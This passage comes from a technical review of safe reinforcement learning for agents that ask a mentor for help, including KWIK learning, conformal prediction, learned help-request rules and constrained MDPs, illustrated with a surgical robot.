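The constants and logarithms also matter. The proof for a finite Littlestone dimension gives them explicitly. For the simplest such class, with a dimension of 1, including them raises the limit on errors after a million steps in one-dimensional space from 100 to about 2,960. The limit on regret is then 0.30, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until about 150 billion steps. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better.

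The agent doesn't need to know L to run the algorithm, but the regret bound is proportional to L. If L were 1,000, the bound in one dimension would take 10^15 steps to fall to 0.01, even ignoring the logarithms. A designer who doesn't know L therefore can't tell how long the run must be before the guarantee is useful.

### When actions change later situations

So far, the robot and the surgeon have faced the same situations whatever they did. In an MDP, an action can lead to worse states, and an agent that only avoids catastrophe may earn little reward. Plaut and colleagues extend the method to MDPs with infinitely many states, while earlier regret guarantees for an agent with a mentor, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, assumed finitely many. Regret again compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor.

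The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first reduction starts with an algorithm that learns the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask the mentor at randomly chosen steps and run the algorithm only on those. If the agent asks at a tenth of its steps and the algorithm makes at most 5 errors on those, it should make at most about 50 errors in the whole run.

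Next, they add the distance check, which limits the loss from each error. Any algorithm that makes few enough errors can now propose the actions, not just Hedge.

The last reduction shows that the agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. Here, local generalization applies to transition probabilities. If the agent in state s takes the mentor's action from state s′, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Suppose these changes add up to at most δ over the whole run. Then, at any step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most δ. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, the agent loses at most about δ × T. Because the agent avoids catastrophe, δ approaches zero for long runs, so regret grows more slowly than T.

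With the newer settings, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a query both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that factor is about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. This slow rate seems to come from learning in many dimensions rather than from the traps, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs where the agent can recover from every mistake.

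This form of local generalization is more demanding when outcomes are certain. If two actions always lead to different next states, swapping them changes the probability of some set of states from 0 to 1. So if the mentor takes one of them in one state and the other in a second state, the two states must be at least 1/L apart. If the surgeon clamps at 4.9 mm and cuts at 5.0 mm, L must be at least 10 per millimetre, and the bound on regret rises in proportion.

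### Asking without anyone to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (AISTATS 2026), Liaw and Plaut study a robot that has no one to ask for help, as when a hospital has no surgeon on call at night. The robot can only decline to operate or follow a procedure it already knows. Declining is always worth 0. Operating is worth at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The procedure works well on a typical patient, and its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between patients. The robot sees the result, with some noise, only if it operates.

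Their first theorem shows why the robot must check how far a patient is from typical before it tries anything. Suppose the probability that a patient is more than r units from typical is 1/r, for every r above 1. Half of all patients are then between 1 and 2 units away, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each group adds at least half a unit to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the value of operating falls by L per unit, a robot that always operates on its first patient has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they would fail this way.

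No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every patient is T units from typical, for much the same reason as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, each 1,000 units from typical, and L is 1. Operating might be worth 1 on every patient or −999 on every patient, and the robot has no evidence either way. If it operates even once, it loses at least 999 in the bad case, but if it never operates, it misses out on 1,000 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, the robot loses about 500 on average at best.

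Under Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, the robot declines every patient more than about ln T units from typical, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that is about 14 units. Within that distance, the robot learns by trial and error. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes, and the robot operates in each cube until the results show with high confidence that operating there does more harm than good. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each operation in some cube loses 1 unit on average, the robot typically operates there more than 100 times before it stops.

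The idea is that errors in this region may be bad but not catastrophic, because none can lose much more than 14L. Liaw and Plaut admit that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, since a long enough run can make up for any of them. The model suits a machine that can damage a few parts while it learns, but not a surgical robot.

They prove that regret grows at most as

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that a patient is more than ln T units from typical)

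again ignoring constants. For any fixed distribution of patients, this is sublinear. But in one dimension, the first term is about 1.9 million after a million steps, when a robot that declined every patient would lose at most a million. The bound only becomes better than that after about 25 million steps. Liaw and Plaut also ran numerical simulations. They left out existing risk-sensitive methods, which either ignore the situation or assume that rewards are linear, because a fair comparison would have been difficult. The simulations therefore can't show whether the algorithm is better than those methods.

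### How much computation this saves

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian inference because of the computation it requires, and point out that local generalization only needs the agent to compute distances. That is true of the distance check, but the algorithm also has to maintain Hedge's weights, which look a lot like a posterior.

In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent multiplies a policy's weight by 1/e whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor, then divides every weight by the total. Bayes' rule gives the same update if each hypothesis is that the mentor follows a certain policy about 73% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, because 0.27 ÷ 0.73 is about 1/e. The earlier algorithm updates more slowly. When run for a million steps in one dimension, it reduces a weight by only 0.7% per disagreement, as if each policy predicted the mentor correctly 50.2% of the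 time.

Computing the weights can also take as much computation as computing a posterior. The agent has to go through every policy in the cover, so its running time is at least proportional to T times the number of policies. For a class with VC dimension d, the cover may need up to (41/ε)^d policies. With ε at 0.0001, as in the one-dimensional example, that is 410,000 policies if d is 1, about 170 billion if d is 2, and about 10^56 if d is 10. The cover for a finite Littlestone dimension also grows exponentially with the dimension. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of parameters, so no computer could list a cover for even a small network. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, though they note that other researchers have found ways to avoid computing some covers explicitly.

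The method still removes a lot of work, because the agent only needs hypotheses about what the mentor does. A Bayesian agent needs hypotheses about how the world behaves and has to plan under each one. The robot learns in which situations the surgeon cuts, without having to predict what happens after a cut or how much each outcome matters. The method also doesn't need good prior probabilities, because its guarantee holds for every mentor in the class. However, the class must contain the mentor's policy, just as a Bayesian agent's prior must contain the true world.

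Another advantage is that the distance check works without Hedge. An ordinary computer can compare a new case with 10,000 stored ones in a fraction of a second. The limit on the risk an error can add depends only on this check, so a designer could replace Hedge with a neural network that imitates the surgeon, and each error would still add at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. However, the designer would lose the guarantee that errors are rare. To keep the added risk below about one percentage point in the one-dimensional example, the network could make no more than 100 errors in a million steps.

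The check is also cruder than the expected-loss threshold because it ignores the stakes. The agent never observes the risks, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The guarantee therefore covers every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, but the robot also calls the surgeon about an unfamiliar bandage as readily as about an unfamiliar artery. A posterior over outcomes would let the robot distinguish the two. Plaut, Zhu and Russell themselves think it would be premature to abandon the Bayesian approach entirely.

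### Where the distance comes from

The simplest way to measure the distance between two camera pictures is to compare them pixel by pixel, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. A thin vessel that changes 20 pixels by 0.5 each moves the picture a distance of about 2.2, while a slightly brighter lamp that changes every pixel by 0.05 moves it a distance of 5. The robot would therefore call the surgeon about the lamp before the vessel. The picture also has 10,000 dimensions, and with n that large, the bound allows a query at practically every step.

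The robot therefore needs a better description of its situation, one in which small distances mean similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that just recorded the size would violate local generalization, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. But someone has to know about the jump to build that description. Much of the knowledge that a Bayesian designer would put into the prior, or into the kernel of a Gaussian process, has to go into the distance measure instead.

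Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new state is from the nearest relevant earlier one, which they consider easier to get than the description itself. In practice, this could be an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is. One such score is how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

The proof still holds if the detector is inaccurate in some ways. If the detector underestimates every distance by a factor of two, the limit on the harm from each error only doubles. But if it sometimes mistakes a very unfamiliar state for a familiar one, the proof puts no useful limit on what the agent may do there. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires the equivalent of a perfect detector, which remains a major open problem, and suggest that future work use a more realistic model.

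Recent detectors can identify unfamiliar inputs well, though not perfectly. In the results that Sommer and Rügamer collected, Llama 3 scored 0.95 out of 1 on this task, but only with sampling. In this case, the agent would therefore need an approximate posterior to measure familiarity well.

Even a detector that is usually right can miss too many unfamiliar situations. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar situations and 5% of familiar ones, and that 1,000 of the robot's next million steps are unfamiliar. The robot would call the surgeon unnecessarily about 50,000 times, or at 5% of steps, which the hospital might accept. But the detector would also miss 50 unfamiliar situations. If acting alone is fatal in one in 50 of those, the robot would kill one patient on average. A lower threshold would catch more unfamiliar situations but also cause more false alarms.

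Records of past operations could reduce the number of queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent such data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. In the ten-dimensional example, covering the space takes roughly 500,000 cases, which a large group of hospitals might have. The records would mostly show common situations, though, so the robot would still have to recognize the rare ones.

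## Error bounds and learned rules for asking

A robot that asks for help in unfamiliar situations depends on a good measure of distance, but some rules for asking need neither a distance nor a posterior. In one rule from learning theory, the agent keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far and acts alone only if they all give the same answer. Other methods set a threshold using past errors, or train a network to recognize when the agent needs help.

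### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized the first idea as KWIK learning. The learner has a class of hypotheses, each of which gives an output for every input. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from this class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then observes the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

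For the surgical robot, "I don't know" means calling the surgeon. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a special case of its framework where the loss is infinite for an error and finite for declining to answer. The infinite loss lowers the expected-loss threshold to zero.

The simplest KWIK method for a finite class is the enumeration algorithm. It works when observations contain no noise:

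1. The learner looks up the output that each remaining hypothesis gives for the new input.
2. If they all agree, it predicts that output.
3. If they disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the true output, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts fights and another, the peacemaker, prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Carl, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. On the first evening Ann comes alone. Two of the six hypotheses predict a fight, so the learner answers "I don't know". There is no fight, so Ann isn't the instigator and four hypotheses remain. Ann and Bob then come together. Only the hypothesis that Bob is the instigator and Carl the peacemaker predicts a fight, so the learner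 again answers "I don't know". This time a fight breaks out, which rules out the other three hypotheses, and the learner can predict every later evening correctly.

Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner choosing among N hypotheses gives that answer at most N − 1 times. With 20 patrons, the limit is 379, while a learner that memorized every group separately might need more than a million such answers.

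Kosoy's agent takes small risks, and the limit on its queries grows only with the logarithm of N. The enumeration algorithm needs no probabilities and never takes a risk, but its limit grows in proportion to N. It also has to check every remaining hypothesis at each step, so it can't handle the 10^40 deterministic environments with 10 states and 4 actions. A learner that memorizes outcomes can handle them, and it answers "I don't know" at most 40 times, once for each combination of state and action.

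### How structure and noise change the bound

A class can contain infinitely many hypotheses and still require few queries. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent travels through a network where each link has three known features, and the cost of a link is a weighted sum of its features, with weights the agent doesn't know. The agent has learned that a link with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a link with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, even though the agent doesn't know the second and third weights individually. These observations don't determine the cost of a link with features (0, 0, 1), and the agent knows that it can't yet predict it.

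An agent that only fitted weights to the data might settle on 1, 1 and 1. It would then estimate the costs of the three possible routes as 14, 13 and 14, and take the middle one forever, although the first route's actual cost is 12. With d features and no noise, the KWIK learner needs to answer "I don't know" at most d times.

Noise makes this much harder. The known bound for weighted sums rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 features (d) and an accuracy (ε) of 0.1, it rises from ten answers to ten million.

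Even one unknown probability can take many observations. To estimate it to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, Li and colleagues' method needs

(1 ÷ 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

observations. For an accuracy of 0.1 percentage points and a δ of 1%, this is about 2.6 million. The formula covers every possible probability, and a sharper bound for rare events would reduce the figure to about 25,000 if the true risk is near 0.2%. The counting agent needed only 504 safe cuts to pass its threshold, but it relied on its prior, and KWIK requires a guarantee for every true value.

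The same method can learn a whole MDP by estimating each transition probability separately. Li and colleagues point out that R-MAX and similar algorithms do this when they divide transitions into known and unknown. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 400 probabilities, and learning them all to within 0.1 takes up to about 226,000 observations.

However, R-MAX gets its observations by trying the unknown actions. KWIK guarantees that the agent's predictions are accurate, but it doesn't make trying those actions safe. In an environment with traps, the observations have to come from a mentor or from records.

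### When the number of queries explodes

Suppose the robot knows 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and exactly one of the billion or so combinations makes the cut fatal. Until the robot has seen the fatal combination, any new one could be it, so the robot has to ask about every new combination, up to 2^30 − 1 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use a class of this kind in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show how demanding KWIK is. A learner that may make mistakes would predict "safe" every time and be wrong only once, but for the surgical robot that one mistake kills a patient.

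The same problem occurs with more natural classes. If a cut is safe only when every fact on some unknown list is true, the number of queries a KWIK learner may need grows as 2^(n/2), where n is the number of facts. Ignoring constants, that is about 33,000 queries for 30 facts and 10^15 for 100. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the same rule with at most n + 1 mistakes.

Learning a threshold can also take many questions. If the robot knows that the maximum safe depth of a cut is one of 1,000 values, it could find the right one with 10 well-chosen questions, halving the range each time. But it can't choose its patients, and in the worst case each new patient rules out only one value, so the robot asks 999 times.

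### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing even one mistake sharply reduces the number of queries. Their learner counts how many of its remaining hypotheses predict each of the two possible answers. If the minority contains at least √N hypotheses, the learner answers "I don't know", which eliminates at least √N of them. If the minority is smaller, it predicts the majority's answer. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses remain, and the learner finishes with the enumeration algorithm. It makes at most about 2√N queries in total.

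This resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to try every floor in order, but with two you can skip floors until the first egg breaks. Sayedi and colleagues prove a limit of (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) queries for N hypotheses when k mistakes are allowed. The table shows this limit for a million hypotheses.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on queries |
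|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The learner doesn't consider how much harm a mistake does, so its one mistake could still be a fatal cut. But for some classes, the designer can choose which kind of mistake the learner makes. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for inputs that are positive if they have at least one feature from an unknown list. If "positive" means dangerous and the features are warning signs, the robot would work as follows:

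- If the patient has a sign that the robot knows to be dangerous, it declines to cut.
- If the patient has only signs that the robot knows to be harmless, it cuts.
- If the patient has exactly one unknown sign and no dangerous one, it calls the surgeon and learns which kind of sign it is.
- If the patient has two or more unknown signs, it declines to cut.

The robot can be wrong only in the last case, by declining a safe cut, and it then learns that all of those signs are harmless. With 30 signs, it makes at most 15 such mistakes and at most 30 queries, and each mistake lowers the limit on queries by two. The robot no longer needs an exponential number of queries because it is allowed to decline some safe cuts. If the model is right, it never makes a dangerous one.

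In this model, however, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. A robot that declines to cut won't find out that the cut would have been safe unless the surgeon examines the case, which takes up her time.

The general algorithm counts hypotheses, which takes too long for large classes. For inputs that a weighted sum separates into two groups with a clear margin, Sayedi and colleagues instead compare the volumes of the sets of weights that predict each answer. Under a uniform prior with noise-free observations, these volumes are proportional to the posterior probabilities of the two answers. Computing them exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, but a randomized algorithm can approximate them in polynomial time. Bayesian inference is therefore tractable here, but only because the sets of weights are convex.

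All these guarantees also assume that the class contains the truth. If every hypothesis on the list fails, the enumeration algorithm shows that the list was wrong, but until then the remaining hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues leave the case where the truth lies outside the class as an open problem.

### Trial runs on request

A robot could also ask someone to test its plan. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that can specify a policy and request trial runs of it (roll-outs). The agent learns where the policy leads without following it itself. Unlike a mentor, whoever carries out the runs doesn't need to know which action is best.

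The agent's "active regret" after T steps provably grows at most as √T, and the number of trial steps it needs grows only as log T. The result covers a large class of MDPs with several regions that the agent can't leave once it enters them. Ignoring constants, going from a million steps to a trillion would multiply the bound on regret by 1,000 but only double the number of trial steps. In simulated grid worlds, the agent did better than R-MAX and another standard learning algorithm.

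These rates look much better than those for agents that rely on distance, but the constants can be very large. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) points out that the regret bound depends on γ*, which roughly measures how harmful an action can be. In the worst case, this makes the bound grow linearly with T. In Heaven or Hell, for instance, the harm from the wrong action grows with the length of the run.

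Trial runs also require a place where failure does no harm. A software agent may be able to test a command on a copy of a database, but a surgical robot would have to rely on a simulator to test a cut.

### Setting the threshold from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns the scores of almost any model into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. The model doesn't need to be Bayesian, and its probabilities don't need to be accurate.

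Suppose a neural network gives each possible action a probability of being the one the surgeon would choose. The designer tests it on 99 past cases that it did not learn from. The score for each case is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the surgeon's actual choice, so a high score means that the network did badly. For an error rate of α and n past cases, the threshold is the score at position

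(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

when the designer lists the scores from lowest to highest. With α at 10%, this is the 90th of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2.

For a new patient, the network might assign probabilities of 75% to cutting, 15% to clamping and 10% to withdrawing. Only cutting remains, so the robot cuts. If the probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, both cutting and clamping would remain, and the robot would ask the surgeon. If no action remains, the robot also asks.

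The proof assumes only that the 99 past cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order, a property called exchangeability. Independent patients from the same population satisfy it. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the surgeon's choice is among the actions the robot keeps. Since the robot takes the surgeon's advice whenever it asks, it departs from her choice in at most 10% of cases.

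A poor network doesn't break this guarantee. It gets high scores on the past cases, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more actions and asks more often. The computation is trivial because the designer only has to sort the scores once.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% is an average over all patients and over the random choice of past cases. If the robot acts alone on half of 1,000 patients, all of its 100 or so errors could fall in that half, making its error rate there 20%. The errors could also be concentrated among patients with unusual anatomy. Any departure from the surgeon's choice counts as one error, whether it leaves a scratch or kills the patient.

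A low error rate requires a lot of data. If the designer sets α to the robot's risk threshold of 1 in 505, the formula needs at least 504 past cases. With fewer, the position it gives is beyond the end of the list, so the robot keeps every action and always asks. An error rate of one in a million would require 999,999 cases. But conformal prediction can combine cases from different states, because its error bound holds only on average, whereas the counting agent must start again for each new state.

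Robots usually make several decisions in a row. If each of 20 steps has an independent error rate of 1%, the chance of completing all 20 without an error is about 82%. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robot planning in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. If a user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, conformal prediction may keep both options, and the robot then asks which bowl the user means.

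For longer tasks, KnowNo treats the whole sequence of steps as one case and scores it by its worst step, so a 1% error rate applies to the complete task. For the surgical robot, 504 past cases would mean 504 complete operations.

### When the agent's own actions change the data

Exchangeability often fails once an agent acts on its own. The designer may have collected the past cases while the surgeon was operating. If the robot cuts slightly too deep, the next picture shows bleeding that rarely occurred in her operations, and the threshold may no longer be right. One error may therefore put the robot in situations where it errs far more often.

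Scoring whole sequences partly solves this problem. As long as the robot keeps the surgeon's choice among its options at every step, and either takes it or asks her, it stays on the path she would have followed. The guarantee limits the chance that the robot ever leaves that path, so it holds even if the robot behaves badly afterwards. But it assumes that the operations are comparable from the start and that each step has one right action. If a new hospital treats sicker patients, the old threshold no longer guarantees the same limit.

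Adding new cases can also distort the data. The robot sees the surgeon's choice only when it calls her, so its new cases are mostly difficult ones. Cases it wrongly considered easy never enter the list, even though the designer most needs to know about them.

KWIK avoids this difficulty because its guarantee holds for every possible sequence of inputs. Li and colleagues designed it for learners whose behaviour influences what they see next. However, such a broad guarantee can require a very large number of queries. Conformal prediction needs far fewer cases because it assumes that the future resembles the past.

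### Learning to recognize when the agent is stuck

A designer can train a network to recognize trouble directly instead of relying on a general error rate. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, PAINT, for agents that can enter states they can't leave by themselves, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. A human can then put the object back and let the agent continue.

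PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still get back to where it started, and asks for help when the estimate falls below 0.5. The agent also learns to avoid such states because its reward there is lower than any other in the environment.

The classifier needs a human to label some states as reversible or irreversible, but not all of them. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so each run has a single point where the labels change. The human can find it by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels.

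Xie and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks:

| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falls into a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug | Drops it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running robot | Flips onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Earlier safe-learning methods needed a label at every step, or 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the running robot. On the mug and peg tasks, the agent asked for help only about once every 25,000 steps, and less often as training went on.

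Getting stuck is not a catastrophe in these experiments, though, because a human can undo it. The agent mostly asks after something has gone wrong, which is soon enough if it has dropped a mug but too late if it has severed an artery. A cut-off of 0.5 is also far too high for the surgical robot, which should ask when the risk is 0.2%.

Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses because of errors in the classifier. If the largest error in any state is δ, the loss is at most

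2δ × (R_max − R_min + ε) ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is the extra penalty for getting stuck. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and ε is negligible, a classifier with a largest error of 1% has a loss limit of 200. The agent can't earn more than 100 in total, so this limit guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to 1, the classifier's error would have to be below 0.005% in every state, including states it has never seen.

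### Asking within a budget

Other learned rules are meant to call an expert before the agent gets into trouble, based on an estimate of how risky or unfamiliar a state is. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) estimates both. It measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement within an ensemble, and risk with another network trained to estimate the chance that the robot will complete its task from the current state. The designer chooses what share of the time the human should be in control, and the method sets its thresholds to match.

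If the budget is 1%, the robot might call the surgeon in the 1% of recent states that look riskiest. A hospital can easily plan around this, but the ranking doesn't measure how dangerous those states are. If 3% of states become dangerous after a change in equipment, a robot that keeps to its budget will handle at least two-thirds of them alone. If none are dangerous, it will still call the surgeon 10,000 times in a million steps. Because the share is fixed, queries won't become rare as the robot improves unless the designer lowers the budget.

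A rule can fail even with an unlimited budget if the agent doesn't detect what has changed. Trinh and colleagues studied this in 2024 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin, but in the test the coin was somewhere else. Asking a mentor for help consistently improved the agent's results, but rules based on its internal state didn't trigger a request until it had already made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, and a rule that looks for unusual internal activity can't react to something the agent doesn't represent.

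YRC-Bench, which Danesh and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests a related problem in several simulated environments. At each step, the agent must decide whether to act or give control to an expert. It trains without the expert, then has to handle both the expert and an unfamiliar environment in the test. A robot arriving at a new hospital would be in a similar position if nobody had yet been able to check whether it calls the surgeon at the right moments.

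### Learning about catastrophes without causing them

A network that learns to recognize catastrophes normally needs examples of them. Xie and colleagues accept that their agent will enter some irreversible states while it explores. In the maze, the agent learned faster if it moved at random after classifying its state as irreversible, because the classifier was then trained on more kinds of irreversible state. This works well for learning about trenches in a simulated maze, but in surgery it would require many different fatal injuries as training examples.

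Rare disasters make the problem worse. If one operation in 1,000 kills the patient, the robot sees ten examples only after about 10,000 operations and ten deaths. Even ten examples are unlikely to cover every way an operation can go wrong. The low-stakes tasks on which Dong and colleagues tested their language-model agents don't cover rare disasters either.

The designer can get examples from a simulator or from records of human errors, although both leave out disasters that nobody anticipated or recorded. A surgeon can also label a picture as dangerous without anyone making the cut, but she has to recognize the danger, and somebody has to choose the right pictures to show her.

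Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, a person who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. A surgical robot could learn from small bleeds that the surgeon was able to stop, but it would have to assume that fatal bleeds have similar warning signs. It would still fail to anticipate a disaster that came without any smaller accident first.

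## Restricting actions instead of asking

An agent that can't learn to recognize every disaster may still avoid disasters if something stops it from taking dangerous actions. Much of safe reinforcement learning works this way, so the agent never has to decide when to ask for help. Instead of a posterior, these methods need another source of knowledge about danger, such as a safe policy to fall back on, a model of the environment, or a person who watches every step.

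### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost for each action in each state, and a limit d on the total cost. The agent then has to

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and V_c(π) is the expected total cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this kind of limit the most widely adopted approach in the field.

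Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty. The agent maximizes

V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, determines how much costs matter. The agent raises λ when its costs are over the limit and lowers it when they are under:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (observed cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The designer has to supply only the costs and the limit, and the agent learns the rest by trial and error.

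Suppose the surgical robot can use a quick procedure, which is worth 1 and kills 1% of patients, or a careful one, which is worth 0.8 and kills 0.1%. Deaths are limited to 0.2% of operations, and each death counts as 1 when λ is updated. The quick procedure has the higher penalized value while λ is below about 22. If λ starts at zero, it stays there until the first patient dies, because the observed death rate until then is zero. With η at 1, each death raises λ by about 1, so the robot switches to the careful procedure only after about 2,800 operations and 28 deaths.

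The robot later returns to the quick procedure, because few patients die under the careful one and λ falls. In the long run it uses the quick procedure in about one operation in nine, which brings the average risk to exactly 0.2%. If η were 25, a single death would make the robot switch to the careful procedure, but it would switch back after about 55 operations without another death.

### Why the limit doesn't prevent a first catastrophe

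A robot can keep to a limit of 0.2% risk of death per operation and still have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death in 500 operations. The limit may also apply only to the average over many episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that safe episodes can then offset unsafe ones in the average, even though they don't undo the harm from an earlier crash.

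The agent may also do most of the harm before it learns to stay within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks, each at three difficulty levels. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. A Lagrangian method did best and was safe in 96% of cases by the end of training, but its rewards were low.

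Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training at the lowest difficulty. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended up safe, but three broke the limit along the way. One of the three, P3O, exceeded it by more than 100% on average over all of training. In two navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit. The researchers explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

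*CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training rounds in which a method exceeds its limit, but counts only rounds after the first 30% of training. A method that exceeded the limit in every round before that point and in none after it would get a perfect score. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most methods struggle to remain safe because training oscillates near the limit, much as the surgical robot switches back and forth between procedures.

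The violations are also mild. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of test tasks, they include touching a hazard, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. The agent can continue after any of these, so a low violation score doesn't show that a method would avoid fatal errors.

### Keeping to the limit from the first episode

An agent can keep its expected cost within the limit from the start if it already has a safe policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for this. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. It does know one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and what that cost is. Before each episode, it does the following:

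1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It raises its estimates of both rewards and costs, by more for actions it has tried less often.
3. If the raised cost of the known safe policy is still too high, it follows that policy.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost is within the limit, and follows the one with the highest raised reward.

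The high reward estimates lead the agent to explore, while the high cost estimates prevent it from trying anything that might exceed the limit. Unlike the Lagrangian robot, this agent assigns a high cost to an unfamiliar action before anything has gone wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy stays within the limit in every episode, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes.

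The computation is moderate for a small environment. In step 4, the agent solves a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps in an episode. But the agent estimates each state separately, so, like the robot that learns by counting, it can't handle camera pictures that never repeat.

The robot may also need an enormous amount of experience before it tries anything new. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, each operation takes 10 steps, the known procedure has a risk of 0.1%, and the limit is 0.2%. With δ at 1% and a planned run of a million operations, the formula keeps the robot on the known procedure for more than 10^14 operations, so the robot stays within the limit by never trying anything else.

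The limit also has to allow some harm, because costs are never negative and the known policy's cost must be strictly below the limit. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the costs with some noise and that each episode starts afresh. A hospital can treat each patient as a new episode, since a death doesn't prevent the next operation, but the fresh-start assumption may fail for an agent that could destroy a power grid, because there may be no next episode.

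Stradi and colleagues consider a harder setting, where an adversary can change the rewards from one episode to the next. Their agent keeps to the limit in every episode by choosing at random between the known safe policy and one that might be better. It sets the probabilities so that the mixture stays within the limit even if the new policy is as bad as the evidence allows.

Suppose the surgical robot's known procedure again has a risk of 0.1% and the limit is 0.2%. If a new procedure might kill every patient, the robot can still try it on about one patient in 1,000. Once evidence shows that the new procedure's risk is at most 1%, the robot can use it on one patient in nine. Every patient's overall risk is within the limit before the robot makes its random choice, but a patient who then gets the untested procedure might be certain to die.

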